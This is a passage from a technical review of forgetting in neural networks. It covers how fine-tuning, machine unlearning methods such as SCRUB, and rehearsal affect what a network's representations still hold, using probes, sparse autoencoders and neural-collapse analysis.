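Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about one billion parameters, and tracked 422 facts from a standard collection. The model initially recalled 87% of them. For 47 of the 54 it got wrong, it ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers but gave a higher probability to some other continuation of the sentence. A model's output can therefore understate what it has stored even before any forgetting. Recall rose to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 training steps, simply because the new documents taught the model to put an answer there.

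The new facts concerned either invented people with random attributes or real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know. Recall of the old facts soon fell in both cases, then partly recovered with the invented people but not with the products. The researchers think this is because the kind of product hints at its manufacturer, so a common shift remains useful and training never removes it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

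To test whether the old facts were still there, they took the change in each weight matrix and removed the single direction along which the matrix had changed most. This direction typically accounted for only about 15% of the change, by squared size. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
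|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The edit uses no old examples, so the facts it restores must still have been in the weights. But it also removes much of what the model had just learned, and stopping training earlier would have given part of the same gain in old recall. With the products, the edit at step 400 raised old recall by 24 points, to 79%, and cut new recall to 66%. When the model first reached 66% on the new facts during training, it still recalled 72% of the old ones. Stopping there would have given 17 of the 24 points, so the edit's advantage was seven points. The advantage was larger earlier in training. At 34% on the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model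 73%.

Even with the edit, old recall at step 400 was eight points below its starting level with the products and 17 points below with the invented people. The edit may have failed to uncover some knowledge that the model kept, but the slow decline in the small transformer suggests that some was lost.

Content that developers try to remove on purpose can remain in the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained decoders on each layer's activations and found that current removal methods mostly suppress the content without erasing it.

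### When the network is nearly full

In all these cases, the network can keep hidden knowledge only if it has room for both the old material and the new. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when it lacks that room. They pretrained small transformers on a mix of English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. To protect the earlier knowledge, they had each model generate text before fine-tuning and penalised it for changing its predictions on that text.

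The penalty nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity, even at high learning rates. But when a model had trained for so long that it was close to capacity, a stronger penalty preserved more of the old knowledge and reduced how much the model learned from the new text. Marek and colleagues conclude that such a model can't absorb new information without overwriting old information.

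That loss differs from a collapse that a new prompt or a few examples can reverse. It may also limit how well the biography results apply to published models. The transformer that kept 96% of its answers learned about only 20,000 new people after 100,000 old ones, at a learning rate 200 times lower than the initial rate in pretraining. A model pretrained close to its capacity, or fine-tuned on much more new material, could have far less left to recover.

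## Removing a class or a task on purpose

Developers sometimes want a network to forget part of its training data. A person may ask a company to delete their photographs, or some of the data may turn out to be wrong, and retraining a large network without that data can cost too much. Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained network with less computation than retraining. Its standard for forgetting is stricter than the one used in work on catastrophic forgetting, because the resulting network should resemble one trained without the data.

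### Hiding a class and removing it

Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits and its owner wants it to forget the nines. Deleting the output for nine stops the network from ever giving that answer but leaves the rest of it unchanged. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) uses this example to distinguish suppressing an output from removing information from the weights.

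Their definition of removal compares two networks. One trains on all the data D and then goes through a removal procedure S, which changes its weights w. The other trains only on the retained data D_r, and any procedure S₀ applied to it afterwards must not depend on the removed data. Let f be a test that someone might run on the weights. Removal is complete for that test if

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0.

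Here P is the distribution of test results over the random choices in training, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. If the KL is zero, the test gives no information about whether the network ever trained on the removed data.

The definition counts only information that the network could not have learned from the retained data. For example, a network that represents eyes has not necessarily kept anything from a deleted photograph of a face, because it could have learned from other photographs that faces have two eyes.

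A network can still classify images correctly after their influence has been completely removed. Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class and kept the rest of the class. A network retrained without the 100 images still classified about 81% of them correctly. Forcing that accuracy to zero would make the removed images stand out. Random labels caused a similar problem because they made the network unusually unsure about the removed images, which could help an observer identify them.

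Their method adds noise to the weights, with more noise on weights that matter less for performance on the retained data. When they removed a whole CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to zero, and overall test accuracy was 2.6 points below that of a retrained network. The network also relearned the class more slowly than it did after hiding the output or training on random labels.

This is encouraging, but it falls far short of the guarantee in the definition. The method also gives an upper limit on the remaining information. That limit was less than one nat (a nat is about 1.4 bits) in a simple low-dimensional problem, but about 458,000 nats for the CIFAR-10 class. A limit that high guarantees very little, although the true amount may be much smaller.

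### Zero accuracy with the old representation

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, explain how a network can stop recognising a class while its representation stays the same. Late in training, the representations of each class tend to gather around their mean μ, and the readout's weights for that class point in the same direction as μ. The researchers analysed a removal method that trains the network to do badly on class k. If the class means stay fixed, the best solution for the readout is

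w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k, with γ between 0 and 1.

The weights for class k then point directly away from the images they used to match, so the network no longer assigns those images to the class.

They tested this by freezing the feature map and applying several removal methods to the readout alone. With one CIFAR-10 class removed, nearly all the methods brought accuracy on that class to zero and kept accuracy on the others at 93% or more. When only the readout could change, even ordinary training on the retained classes was enough to remove the class from the outputs. The representation stayed the same, so zero accuracy on a removed class is not evidence that the network's representation of that class has changed.

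A network can match a retrained network's outputs exactly and still keep information about the removed examples in its representations. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves this with a short construction, which takes a retrained network whose readout has the weight matrix W and adds a vector z with Wz = 0 to the representation φ(x) of every removed example x. Since W(φ(x) + z) = Wφ(x), all the outputs stay the same, but a probe that is sensitive to z can pick out the removed examples.

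### What a retrained network can still separate

Yong and colleagues used each of seven published methods to remove the airplane class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They then froze each network's feature map and fitted a linear probe to all ten classes with the original labels.

| Network | Output, airplanes | Output, other classes | Probe, airplanes | Probe, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
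| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0.0% | 98.7% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 99.0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 49.4% | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 27.6% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0.0% | 97.4% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 96.9% | 70.2% | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 97.9% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 98.4% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

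The retrained network had never trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, but it scored 45% on them under the probe, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Its features came from the other nine classes and from earlier training on CIFAR-100, which the original network also had. As with the comparison network of Hess and colleagues, only the excess over this score counts as residue. The excess is about 25 points for SSD and POUR-D, 30 for Amnesiac and 38 for POUR-P.

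Boundary Shrink and UNSIR came fairly close to the reference on airplanes, but they also damaged the other classes. A method can lower probe accuracy on one class by damaging the whole representation, so the last column is as important as the one before it.

*POUR* (2025) aims to remove a class from the representation using only that class's data, since privacy rules or practical limits may make the retained data unavailable. Despite this aim, the POUR-P version left the most residue. It changes only the final representation and leaves all the earlier layers unchanged.

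The excess depends on how researchers fit the probe. Gao and colleagues also removed single classes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and their retrained reference averaged 77% under a probe, compared with 45% here. The choice of class, the earlier training and the fitting of the probe could all explain part of the difference. Someone who compared SSD's 70% with that 77% would wrongly conclude that nothing was left. A reference is therefore useful only if it has the same training and probe as the network under test.

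Results for one removed class may not hold for others. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) removes one class at a time and tests whether the class can be recovered without real training images. Both the ease of recovery and the accuracy of a probe on the frozen network vary by class.

### Why the probe isn't enough for SCRUB

SCRUB trains a network to differ from the original network's predictions on the removed class and to match them on everything else. It looks almost perfect in the table, where its probe accuracy on airplanes is less than a percentage point above the reference. But when Yong and colleagues compared its representations with those of ten networks they had retrained from different random seeds, they found little resemblance.

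One comparison concerned direction. For a set of images, they calculated the average movement of the representation from the original network to the new one,

Δ = average over x of [φ_new(x) − φ_original(x)],

and took the cosine of the angle between the movement caused by SCRUB and the movement caused by retraining. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and a negative value partly opposite directions. On airplanes, SCRUB scored 0.93, close to the 0.96 of a further retrained network. On the other classes it scored −0.28, and the further retrained network scored 0.54. In a separate comparison with one retrained network, SCRUB had also moved the average representation of those other classes more than four times as far.

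The other comparison used the similarity score CKA. On airplanes, the additional retrained network had an average similarity of 0.80 to the ten references, while the network treated with SCRUB had only 0.52. The original network, which had trained on airplanes and undergone no removal, scored 0.58. By this measure, SCRUB made the representation of airplanes less like a retrained network's.

Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the gap. Similarities between the retrained networks mostly lay between 0.78 and 0.84, and all seven removal methods gave values outside that range. The additional retrained network fell inside it, as expected.

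Still, SCRUB may have changed the representation in ways that reveal nothing about airplanes, and its large movement on the other classes suggests that at least some of the difference from the reference is of this kind. The probe result is good evidence that little linearly readable information about airplanes remained beyond what the reference had, though the geometry strongly suggests that SCRUB did not produce the same network as retraining would have. Someone who only wants the class gone may care more about the probe result, while an auditor checking whether a network is equivalent to a retrained one needs both.

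Relearning speed and probe accuracy rank the methods differently. When Yong and colleagues briefly trained the networks on a few airplane images, SSD and POUR-D regained the class sooner than the retrained networks, which fits their high probe accuracy. Amnesiac did not regain it within the time allowed, despite a probe accuracy of 75%. SCRUB was the fastest, but by then its accuracy on the other nine classes was zero. It was probably labeling almost every image an airplane, in which case its speed is poor evidence that it had retained the class.

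SCRUB's success at the output also depended on the setting. A larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, still classified 68% of images from the removed class correctly after SCRUB.

### Whether training on the retained data helps

Many removal methods also train on the retained data, mainly to keep the other classes accurate. This training might also erase what the network still represents of the removed class or task by repurposing the old features. In the grammar experiment, fine-tuning on the kept rules alone eventually destroyed the representations of the deleted rules, but only long after the output had changed.

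Gao and colleagues provide a direct comparison. They fine-tuned the original network on the retained classes, with no other removal step, and fitted a probe to all the classes. These are its mean accuracies on the removed ones:

| Data and number of classes removed | Original | Fine-tuned on retained data | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94.0% | 89.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 94.0% | 90.4% | 67.3% |
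| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 75.0% | 73.8% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.9% | 74.5% | 60.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 class | 60.8% | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.1% | 63.8% | 30.4% |

Fine-tuning on retained data closed about a quarter of the gap between the original and the reference for a single CIFAR-10 class, and only 6% for 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, so most of the residue remained. It didn't fully suppress the output either, since the network still classified 48% of the removed CIFAR-10 images correctly. When Golatkar and colleagues used the same approach, 90% of the removed class was still classified correctly. Longer training might have removed more.

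In the third row, the reference unexpectedly did better on the removed class than the network that had trained on it. This may be because the score counts only images of that class, so a probe that assigns too many images to the class scores well, and its errors on other classes aren't counted. Subtracting the reference then gives a negative residue, which has no sensible meaning, so differences for a single class need some caution.

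Training on retained data seems to have more effect when it also acts directly on the removed classes. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50. They attached small modules to its intermediate layers and trained with two losses at each. One loss moved the representations of removed images towards those of retained images, and the other trained the layer to classify the retained images correctly. They measured residue with an index of the information about the removed classes in the network's last blocks. The index is 0 for the retrained reference and 1 for the original network.

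The full method scored 0.05 on the index. Removing the retained-data loss at the intermediate layers raised the index to 0.21 and slightly raised test accuracy on the retained classes, from 73.8% to 74.4%. So at those layers the retained data helped to remove the residue but didn't visibly protect the other classes. Perhaps keeping the retained classes well separated left less room for features useful only for the removed classes, but the comparison doesn't test this.

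Lee and colleagues treat a low CKA similarity to the original network as a sign of success, and their method reduced it to 39 on a scale of 100. A network retrained without the data had a similarity of 86. Their method therefore changed the representation far more than retraining did, so the two results aren't equivalent.

Gao and colleagues also overshot the reference. They fixed the readout's weights to the class means so that it could not turn away from a class, which meant that removal had to change the representation. Combined with UNSIR, which uses artificial noise to damage the network's handling of a class and then repairs its handling of the others, this method cut probe accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class to 31%, compared with 77% for the reference. They count a score below the reference as an improvement, and it may be one if the aim is to make the class hard to recognise. But by the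 standard of Golatkar and colleagues, the network now differs from a retrained one in the opposite direction, and that difference could itself reveal the removal.

### Removing a skill from a language model

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to remove whole skills from the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They used 21 multiple-choice tasks, each cut down to two possible answers. The model first trained on the correct answers and then on answers picked at random, with a new pick in every pass through the data. If the forgetting spread to the whole task, the model would get half of the new questions right. The researchers measured this as

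forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after removal) / (accuracy after fine-tuning − ½),

which is 1 for complete forgetting and 0 for none.

The model learned to give nearly random answers to the questions it had trained on, but the effect on other questions varied widely. Accuracy fell to 50% on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, but stayed at 86% on the easier set of ARC science questions and at 69% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language tasks like RTE are generally easier to remove than common-sense ones. WNLI, another language task, is a large exception at 97%, as are the harder ARC questions at 50%. The 50% scores partly reflect the design, because training stopped once test accuracy dropped below that level.

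Forgetting depended more on the task used for testing than on the task used for removal. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions well but began to guess on sentence tasks. A task's difficulty didn't predict how far forgetting would spread, but forgetting spread somewhat further where the model had been less confident and where its hidden states varied less between questions. The trends were similar with reversed answers instead of random ones, and in two other language models.

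Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the hidden states to tell correct question-and-answer pairs from incorrect ones. The random labels had little effect on the probe's accuracy, even on tasks where the model itself had started to guess on new questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* later reached a similar conclusion about newer removal methods.

The experiment had no retrained reference, and it is hard to say what the reference should be for a skill like judging whether one sentence follows from another, because nobody can list the pretraining documents that taught it. Yong and colleagues suggest a workable alternative for data used only in fine-tuning, which is to start again from the pretrained model and leave those data out. Here that reference would be the pretrained model itself, and the probe worked about as well on it as on the later versions. The result is therefore good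 evidence that training on random labels failed to remove what the model had learned in pretraining, but it doesn't show that anything remained from the fine-tuning on correct answers.

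## Tracking individual features through later training

A probe gives one score for a whole class or task, and that score can stay the same while the network loses some of the features behind it and gains others. A network that once recognised bison by their brown fur and the grass around them may later recognise them only by the grass. *Lost or Hidden?* and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* track individual features through later training.

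Single activations are too coarse for tracking individual features, because most of them respond to several unrelated patterns. A network usually has more patterns to represent than it has activations, so it spreads each pattern over many activations, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained to separate these patterns. It converts a representation into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the representation from the nonzero ones. Because it can use only a few numbers at a time, each one tends to correspond to a single recurring pattern, such as brown fur or wheels. These numbers are the features that the two papers track.

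### Five possible outcomes

In *Lost or Hidden?*, researchers trained a ResNet-18 on a task t and fitted an autoencoder to its representations of that task's images, h_t(x). The autoencoder had twice as many features as the representation has activations, and about ten of them were active per image. After training the network on s more tasks, the researchers passed its new representations of the same images, h_{t+s}(x), through the unchanged autoencoder to see which of the old features it still detected.

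If later training has merely rotated the representation, the old autoencoder will miss most features, for the same reason that an old readout fails. The researchers therefore also fitted a linear map from the later representation back to the earlier one. They chose the matrix W and the vector b that minimise the average of

‖W h_{t+s}(x) + b − h_t(x)‖²

over the training images of task t, then applied the map and the old autoencoder to test images.

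A feature counts as active for the task if it exceeds its own average on at least 5% of the images. For features that stop being active, the researchers also trained a linear classifier on the later representation, without the map, to predict which images had originally activated the feature. They scored the classifier with F1, which combines the share of those images it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that finds none of the images.

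| Outcome | Old autoencoder, later representation | After the linear map | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | Active | | |
| Seemingly deleted | Inactive | | |
| Recovered | Inactive | Active | |
| Decodable | Inactive | Inactive | F1 above 0 |
| Lost | Inactive | Inactive | F1 of 0 |

Every seemingly deleted feature is then either recovered, decodable or lost.

Feature 687 comes from a network that learned two tasks of 20 classes each from Tiny ImageNet. After the first task, 76 images activated it, and the images that activated it most strongly showed bison on grass, green plants and water. After the second task, it no longer met the 5% rule, so it seemed to have been deleted. The linear map recovered it, and 77 images then activated it. The top images showed much the same things as before, but now included a girl in a sombrero.

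The classifier for this feature had an F1 of 0.80. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on images with the feature and on images without it, was 0.97. If there were 1,000 test images, the usual number for 20 classes of this collection, these scores would fit a classifier that found about 75 of the 76 images with the feature and wrongly picked out about 37 others. The network had evidently kept most of the information about the feature.

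### Four training methods compared

The researchers ran this procedure on networks trained in four ways: plain fine-tuning, EWC, LwF, and DER++. EWC protects important parameters. LwF uses distillation, which means training one network to match another's outputs, to preserve the old network's responses to new images. DER++ combines distillation with rehearsal by training on stored old examples and on the outputs the network gave for them earlier.

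The methods differed widely in output forgetting when the researchers split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes:

| Method | First task, before the second | First task, after the second | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.3% | 66.9% | 96.4% |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | 89.0% |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | 96.5% |

The methods ranked in a similar order by the share of features that seemed to be deleted. In the two-task runs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, this share was largest for plain fine-tuning and EWC, and smaller for LwF and DER++. With DER++ on CIFAR-10, the number of active features even rose after the second task, perhaps because rehearsal led the network to use new features for the old images.

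The linear map restored many of the missing features under every method. It helped most with LwF, then EWC. With LwF, almost no feature on Tiny ImageNet still seemed deleted after the map was applied. DER++ had fewer apparent deletions than plain fine-tuning, but the map restored a smaller share of them than it did for LwF. A more flexible three-layer map did slightly worse in most cases, and at best restored one to three more features.

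In a longer run with ten Tiny ImageNet tasks, the share of seemingly deleted features grew as tasks accumulated under every method, though the growth slowed under DER++. The map still restored many features after several tasks, but its success declined somewhat under plain fine-tuning, EWC and DER++. The classifiers also became less accurate under plain fine-tuning and DER++ but hardly changed under LwF.

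DER++ had the best overall output accuracy in the ten-task run. It also kept more of the old accuracy than LwF when the researchers tested each task's original probe on later representations without refitting it. LwF had the advantage only after the map was applied, when its probe accuracy stayed nearly constant. *Lost or Hidden?* concludes that DER++ preserves old abilities more at the output, while LwF and EWC preserve more of the internal organisation.

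This contrast is plausible for LwF. Its penalty keeps the old readout's scores steady. Those scores are linear functions of the representation, so the penalty should favour changes that a linear map can undo. The result also fits Hess and colleagues' finding that LwF kept some information specific to an old task.

The case for EWC is weaker. Its network scored 21 points below the plainly fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, before there was any earlier task to protect. A network that has learned less may have simpler features, which a linear map can more easily restore. Each network also had its own autoencoder, so the researchers were tracking different features under each method.

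A similar problem affects DER++. Recovery rates cover only the features that seem deleted, and if rehearsal keeps the robust features active, those that seem deleted will be harder to restore. DER++ could then have a lower recovery rate even if it preserves features better overall. To separate these possibilities, researchers could fit one autoencoder after the first task, then continue training copies of that network with each of the four methods.

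### What recovery shows

None of the features in the experiment counted as lost, but this is weak evidence that later training hides features without erasing them, because the definition makes the result almost inevitable. Suppose a feature is present in 76 of 1,000 images and a classifier picks half of all the images at random. It will pick about 38 of the 76 images with the feature and 462 without it, for an F1 of 0.13. That score is high enough for the feature to count as decodable, even though the classifier was only guessing.

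Some published examples are better than guessing but still weak. One feature from the CIFAR-10 run, responding to a mixture of cats and cars, had an F1 of 0.28 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper acknowledges that a feature with a very low F1 may be only marginally recoverable. A cut-off based on balanced accuracy, with an untrained network for comparison, would make the category more meaningful.

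A feature can also count as "seemingly deleted" after a small change, such as a drop from activating on 6% of images to 4.9%. The researchers tried other cut-offs between 0.6% and 20% and found much the same pattern, but only for LwF on the two Tiny ImageNet tasks. The rule for recovery counts how many images activate a feature after the map, but doesn't check whether they are the same images. For feature 687, the similar pictures and the classifier's scores provide the evidence that this count lacks.

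The larger difficulty is that the linear map's success doesn't show that the later network kept its old features. To fit the map, the researchers needed the old images and the old network's activations for them, neither of which is available to the later network. The map also worked on images that weren't used to fit it, so it hadn't just memorised the training images, and the later representation must contain the information. But the network could have learned that information from the second task. If that task teaches it about brown dogs on lawns, the map could combine the resulting features into a fairly good detector of bison on grass.

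Hess and colleagues raised the same objection to whole-task probes, and their comparison network is the control missing here. Researchers could fit a map from the comparison network's representation to h_t(x) and count the features it recovers. Only features recovered from the original network beyond that number would be residue.

The autoencoder's features are also only proxies for the patterns the network uses. In these experiments, the autoencoders reconstructed more than 60% of the variation in the representations, so up to 40% may have gone untracked. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every sparse autoencoder builds in assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts, and that these assumptions determine which concepts the autoencoder can detect. A different type of autoencoder might therefore have produced different counts of deleted and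 recovered features.

Changes over time are more informative than the category labels because the autoencoder and test images stay the same while the network continues training. Classifier scores declined under plain fine-tuning and DER++, which shows that a linear readout could extract less and less information about the old features, regardless of where the remaining information came from.

### Rotation, fading and overlap

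*Putting a Face to Forgetting* offers an account of how features become hard to read. It treats a representation as a sum of feature vectors,

a(x) = Σ f_i(x) φ_i,

where f_i(x) is the strength of feature i in the input x, and φ_i is the vector that represents it. Later training can rotate this vector or change its length. If the vector gets shorter, the feature fades, and if it rotates towards other vectors, they overlap. The paper measures how much of the representation a feature has to itself by its allocated capacity,

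C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i · φ_j)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i.

Two feature vectors of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If one rotates until the angle between them is 60 degrees, both capacities fall to 0.8. If it then fades to half its length, its own capacity drops to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. Fading therefore does more harm to features that already overlap.

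A rotated or faded feature can keep its full capacity if it stays at right angles to all the others. The old readout then misreads it, but a new one can correct the error completely, so this is output forgetting without representation forgetting. The paper's claim that later layers can't make up for lost capacity seems too strict. In the two-vector example, a readout at right angles to one vector responds only to the other, even when the vectors are 60 degrees apart. Lost capacity does lasting damage when noise obscures a faint feature, or when there are more features than dimensions and a linear readout can't avoid all the others.

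### When two tasks share features

The paper uses a small model to work out which features are at risk. The representation is the sum above, and a readout w turns it into a prediction ŷ(x) = w · a(x). Training on a new task with labels y(x) and learning rate η changes each feature vector, on average, by

Δφ_i = −η · average[(ŷ(x) − y(x)) f_i(x)] · w.

If a feature never occurs in the new data, f_i(x) is always zero, so its vector doesn't change unless training uses weight decay. This is the safest case, and it resembles that of the deleted grammar rules, which weight decay also left unprotected.

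A feature that occurs in both tasks but has a different role in each is much more vulnerable to forgetting. For example, asphalt in the background helps to distinguish trucks from dogs. If the network then has to distinguish horses from birds, asphalt may still appear in some pictures but not help much. The network will make errors on pictures with asphalt, and training will change the feature's vector to correct them, regardless of the effect on recognizing trucks.

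To test this, the researchers built the model with 80 features and 20 activations, trained it on five tasks in a row, and varied how many features the tasks shared and whether those features kept their roles. They measured forgetting as the share of the original score that the model lost. With no shared features, forgetting was close to zero. With all features shared, it was 0.21 if their roles stayed the same, 0.33 if the roles were reversed, and 0.36 if the old and new roles were unrelated.

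The gap between 0.33 and 0.36 is small, but forgetting was clearly worse when shared features changed roles than when their roles stayed the same. This fits Ramasesh and colleagues' earlier finding that forgetting is worst between moderately similar tasks.

A linear probe separated harmless changes from harmful ones. When the roles stayed the same, probe accuracy hardly fell. Training on the later tasks had lengthened the shared vectors by over 40%, so the old readout overestimated features that were otherwise intact. When the roles were reversed, the probe's score fell by 0.16, even though the vectors had grown longer and their capacities had increased. The researchers attribute this drop to a rearrangement of the vectors. With 80 features in 20 dimensions, the network has to arrange them so that their interference does little harm to the current task, and the new arrangement suited the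 new task but not the old one. The paper's capacity measure can therefore miss a loss that a probe detects.

Adding layers made forgetting much worse when tasks shared features, and caused some forgetting even when they shared none. In a deep network, each feature depends on computations in several earlier layers, and training can alter those computations as it adjusts other features. Unused features are therefore probably more prone to being forgotten in real networks than the simple equation suggests.

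### Fading in a trained image network

The researchers then looked for these changes in a vision transformer that learned to classify CIFAR-10 images two classes at a time, with a separate readout for each pair. To follow a feature's vector from task to task, they used a crosscoder, a type of autoencoder that describes several saved copies of a network with a single set of features but gives each copy its own vector for every feature. For each task, they tracked the five features that mattered most to its readout.

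Overlap between these features changed little, but their vectors grew during training on their own task and usually shrank afterwards. Many of the features that mattered for the first task, telling dogs from trucks, seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass. These features stayed active in later tasks, but their usefulness changed, as in the model's worst case. When all classes shared one readout, the vectors shrank less and overlap increased more, so the main form of damage depends on the set-up.

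To test whether the old readouts failed only because they no longer matched the features, the researchers built new ones from the features' current vectors, weighted by their original importance. Accuracy recovered on the first task, which shares features with the second, but barely on the others. They conclude that fading caused most of the accuracy loss.

That is consistent with the successful linear maps in *Lost or Hidden?*, because a fitted map can amplify a faded feature and cancel out others that interfere with it. The new readouts were not fitted to any data and relied on the crosscoder having found the right vectors. The crosscoder's training also penalises long vectors, which could exaggerate the fading. A refitted linear probe would have been a fairer test of how much information was left. The researchers call the results preliminary because they come from one small network and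 another crosscoder might find different features.

Unexpectedly, important features in earlier layers gained capacity as training went on, although previous work had found these layers mostly stable. One background feature that had faded from the last layer after the first task seemed to reappear in a middle layer after the fifth. The paper suggests that future methods might restore faded features from copies in earlier layers.

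Other researchers use autoencoders to protect features during training. Ning, Xue and colleagues argue that EWC works poorly in large language models partly because each weight contributes to many kinds of knowledge, so protecting individual weights is too coarse. They instead penalise changes to the features of a pretrained autoencoder. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation to preserve autoencoder features as a language model learns new tasks. Each method can directly protect only the features its autoencoder detects.

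## Rehearsal with a small store of old examples

Rehearsal protects old knowledge more directly than penalties on weights or features do, because the network keeps training on a few stored examples of each old task. In the ten-task experiment by Davari and colleagues, storing a few images per class raised output accuracy far more than probe accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared both over a much wider range of buffer sizes, up to nearly all of the old data, and concluded that a small buffer keeps old classes separable in the representation, but accurate outputs need a far larger one.

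### From an empty buffer to a full one

The experiments used CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and CUB200 (photographs of 200 kinds of bird), each divided into ten tasks. A ResNet-18 was trained on the first two datasets from random starting parameters. Two networks already trained on ImageNet were also used, a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on CUB200. Training on each task continued until performance stopped improving.

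Lanzillotta and colleagues ran the sequences in three standard settings:

| Setting | What a new task brings | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | New classes with their own readout | Choose among the classes of one task, knowing which task it is |
| Class-incremental | New classes in a shared readout | Choose among all the classes so far |
| Domain-incremental | New pictures under the old labels | Choose among the same labels throughout |

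In the domain-incremental version of CIFAR-100, the same ten labels returned in every task, so by the end each label covered ten different classes.

After each task, the researchers moved a fixed percentage of its images into the buffer. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a 5% buffer holds 25 from each. Every batch contained equal shares of images from all the tasks so far. Without this balance, old classes can become so rare in training that their representations shrink towards zero and the readout's weights for them become indistinguishable, an effect known as minority collapse.

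Representation forgetting fell steeply with the first few stored examples. Output forgetting fell much more slowly, and the gap between the two closed only near 100% rehearsal. The gap was wide in the two settings with a shared readout and much narrower in the task-incremental one. Three rehearsal methods with more elaborate designs, including DER, also left a gap. DER's successor, DER++, preserved outputs better than internal organisation in *Lost or Hidden?*.

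Lanzillotta and colleagues show most of these results as curves, but they give exact figures for one variant. In it, they split CIFAR-100 into four tasks of 25 classes, used a 5% buffer, and passed the representation through a layer of only ten numbers before the readout. They added the narrow layer to imitate language models, which choose among far more tokens than their representations have dimensions.

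| Setting | Output forgetting | Representation forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 points | 26.2 points |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 points | 35.1 points |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 points | 14.9 points |

All three rows show the gap, but they also show substantial representation forgetting. Ten numbers are few for representing 100 classes, and the losses may well be smaller in an ordinary ResNet. Still, a drop of 15 to 35 points is hard to reconcile with the general claim that small buffers prevent representation forgetting. In the class-incremental row, output accuracy drops partly because the network chooses among 25 classes after the first task and among 100 after the last, which isn't forgetting.

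The probe trained on the full old dataset, with 500 labelled images per class, while the network's own readout had only the 25 in the buffer, so part of the gap may come from the extra labels. Fitting a probe to the buffer alone would show how large that part is.

The experiment also lacks a comparison network that was never trained on the old task. Hess and colleagues used one, and in their test a small rehearsal buffer did not clearly preserve information specific to that task. The two results are compatible if rehearsal mainly keeps general features arranged in a way that suits the old classes. That would help in classifying old images, but it would not count as residue.

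The networks pretrained on ImageNet showed negligible representation forgetting, even with very small buffers. This is only limited evidence that rehearsal helps, because ImageNet features probably separate most of the old classes anyway. In Hess and colleagues' experiment, however, a network that also started from ImageNet quickly lost much of its generality.

### The subspace that current classes occupy

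To explain the gap, Lanzillotta and colleagues start from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. If a classifier keeps training after it has fitted all its training images, the representations of each class's images gather ever more tightly around their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and point as far away from each other as possible. With K classes, the cosine between any two means approaches −1/(K − 1), which puts three means 120 degrees apart. The readout's weights for each class also line up with that class's mean. Gao and colleagues used this property to explain how a network can stop predicting a class it still represents.

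The pattern appeared in all three settings, although with separate readouts it held only within each task. It appears in the images the network trains on, here those from the current task and the buffer. Old images outside the buffer can behave quite differently.

The class means are measured from their common centre, so they add up to zero, and K of them span only K − 1 dimensions. While a ResNet-18 trains on ten classes without rehearsal, the class means therefore span nine of its representation's 512 dimensions. Lanzillotta and colleagues call this span the active subspace, S. The readout's weights also lie in S, so nothing outside S affects the network's answers.

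The researchers found that shortly after each change of task, the mean of an old class, projected onto S, fell to almost zero, so on average the readout favoured none of the current classes over the others. Individual old images still had components in S (one bicycle might resemble a lamp and another a chair), but these components had no common direction. Classes from future tasks, which the network had never seen, behaved the same way.

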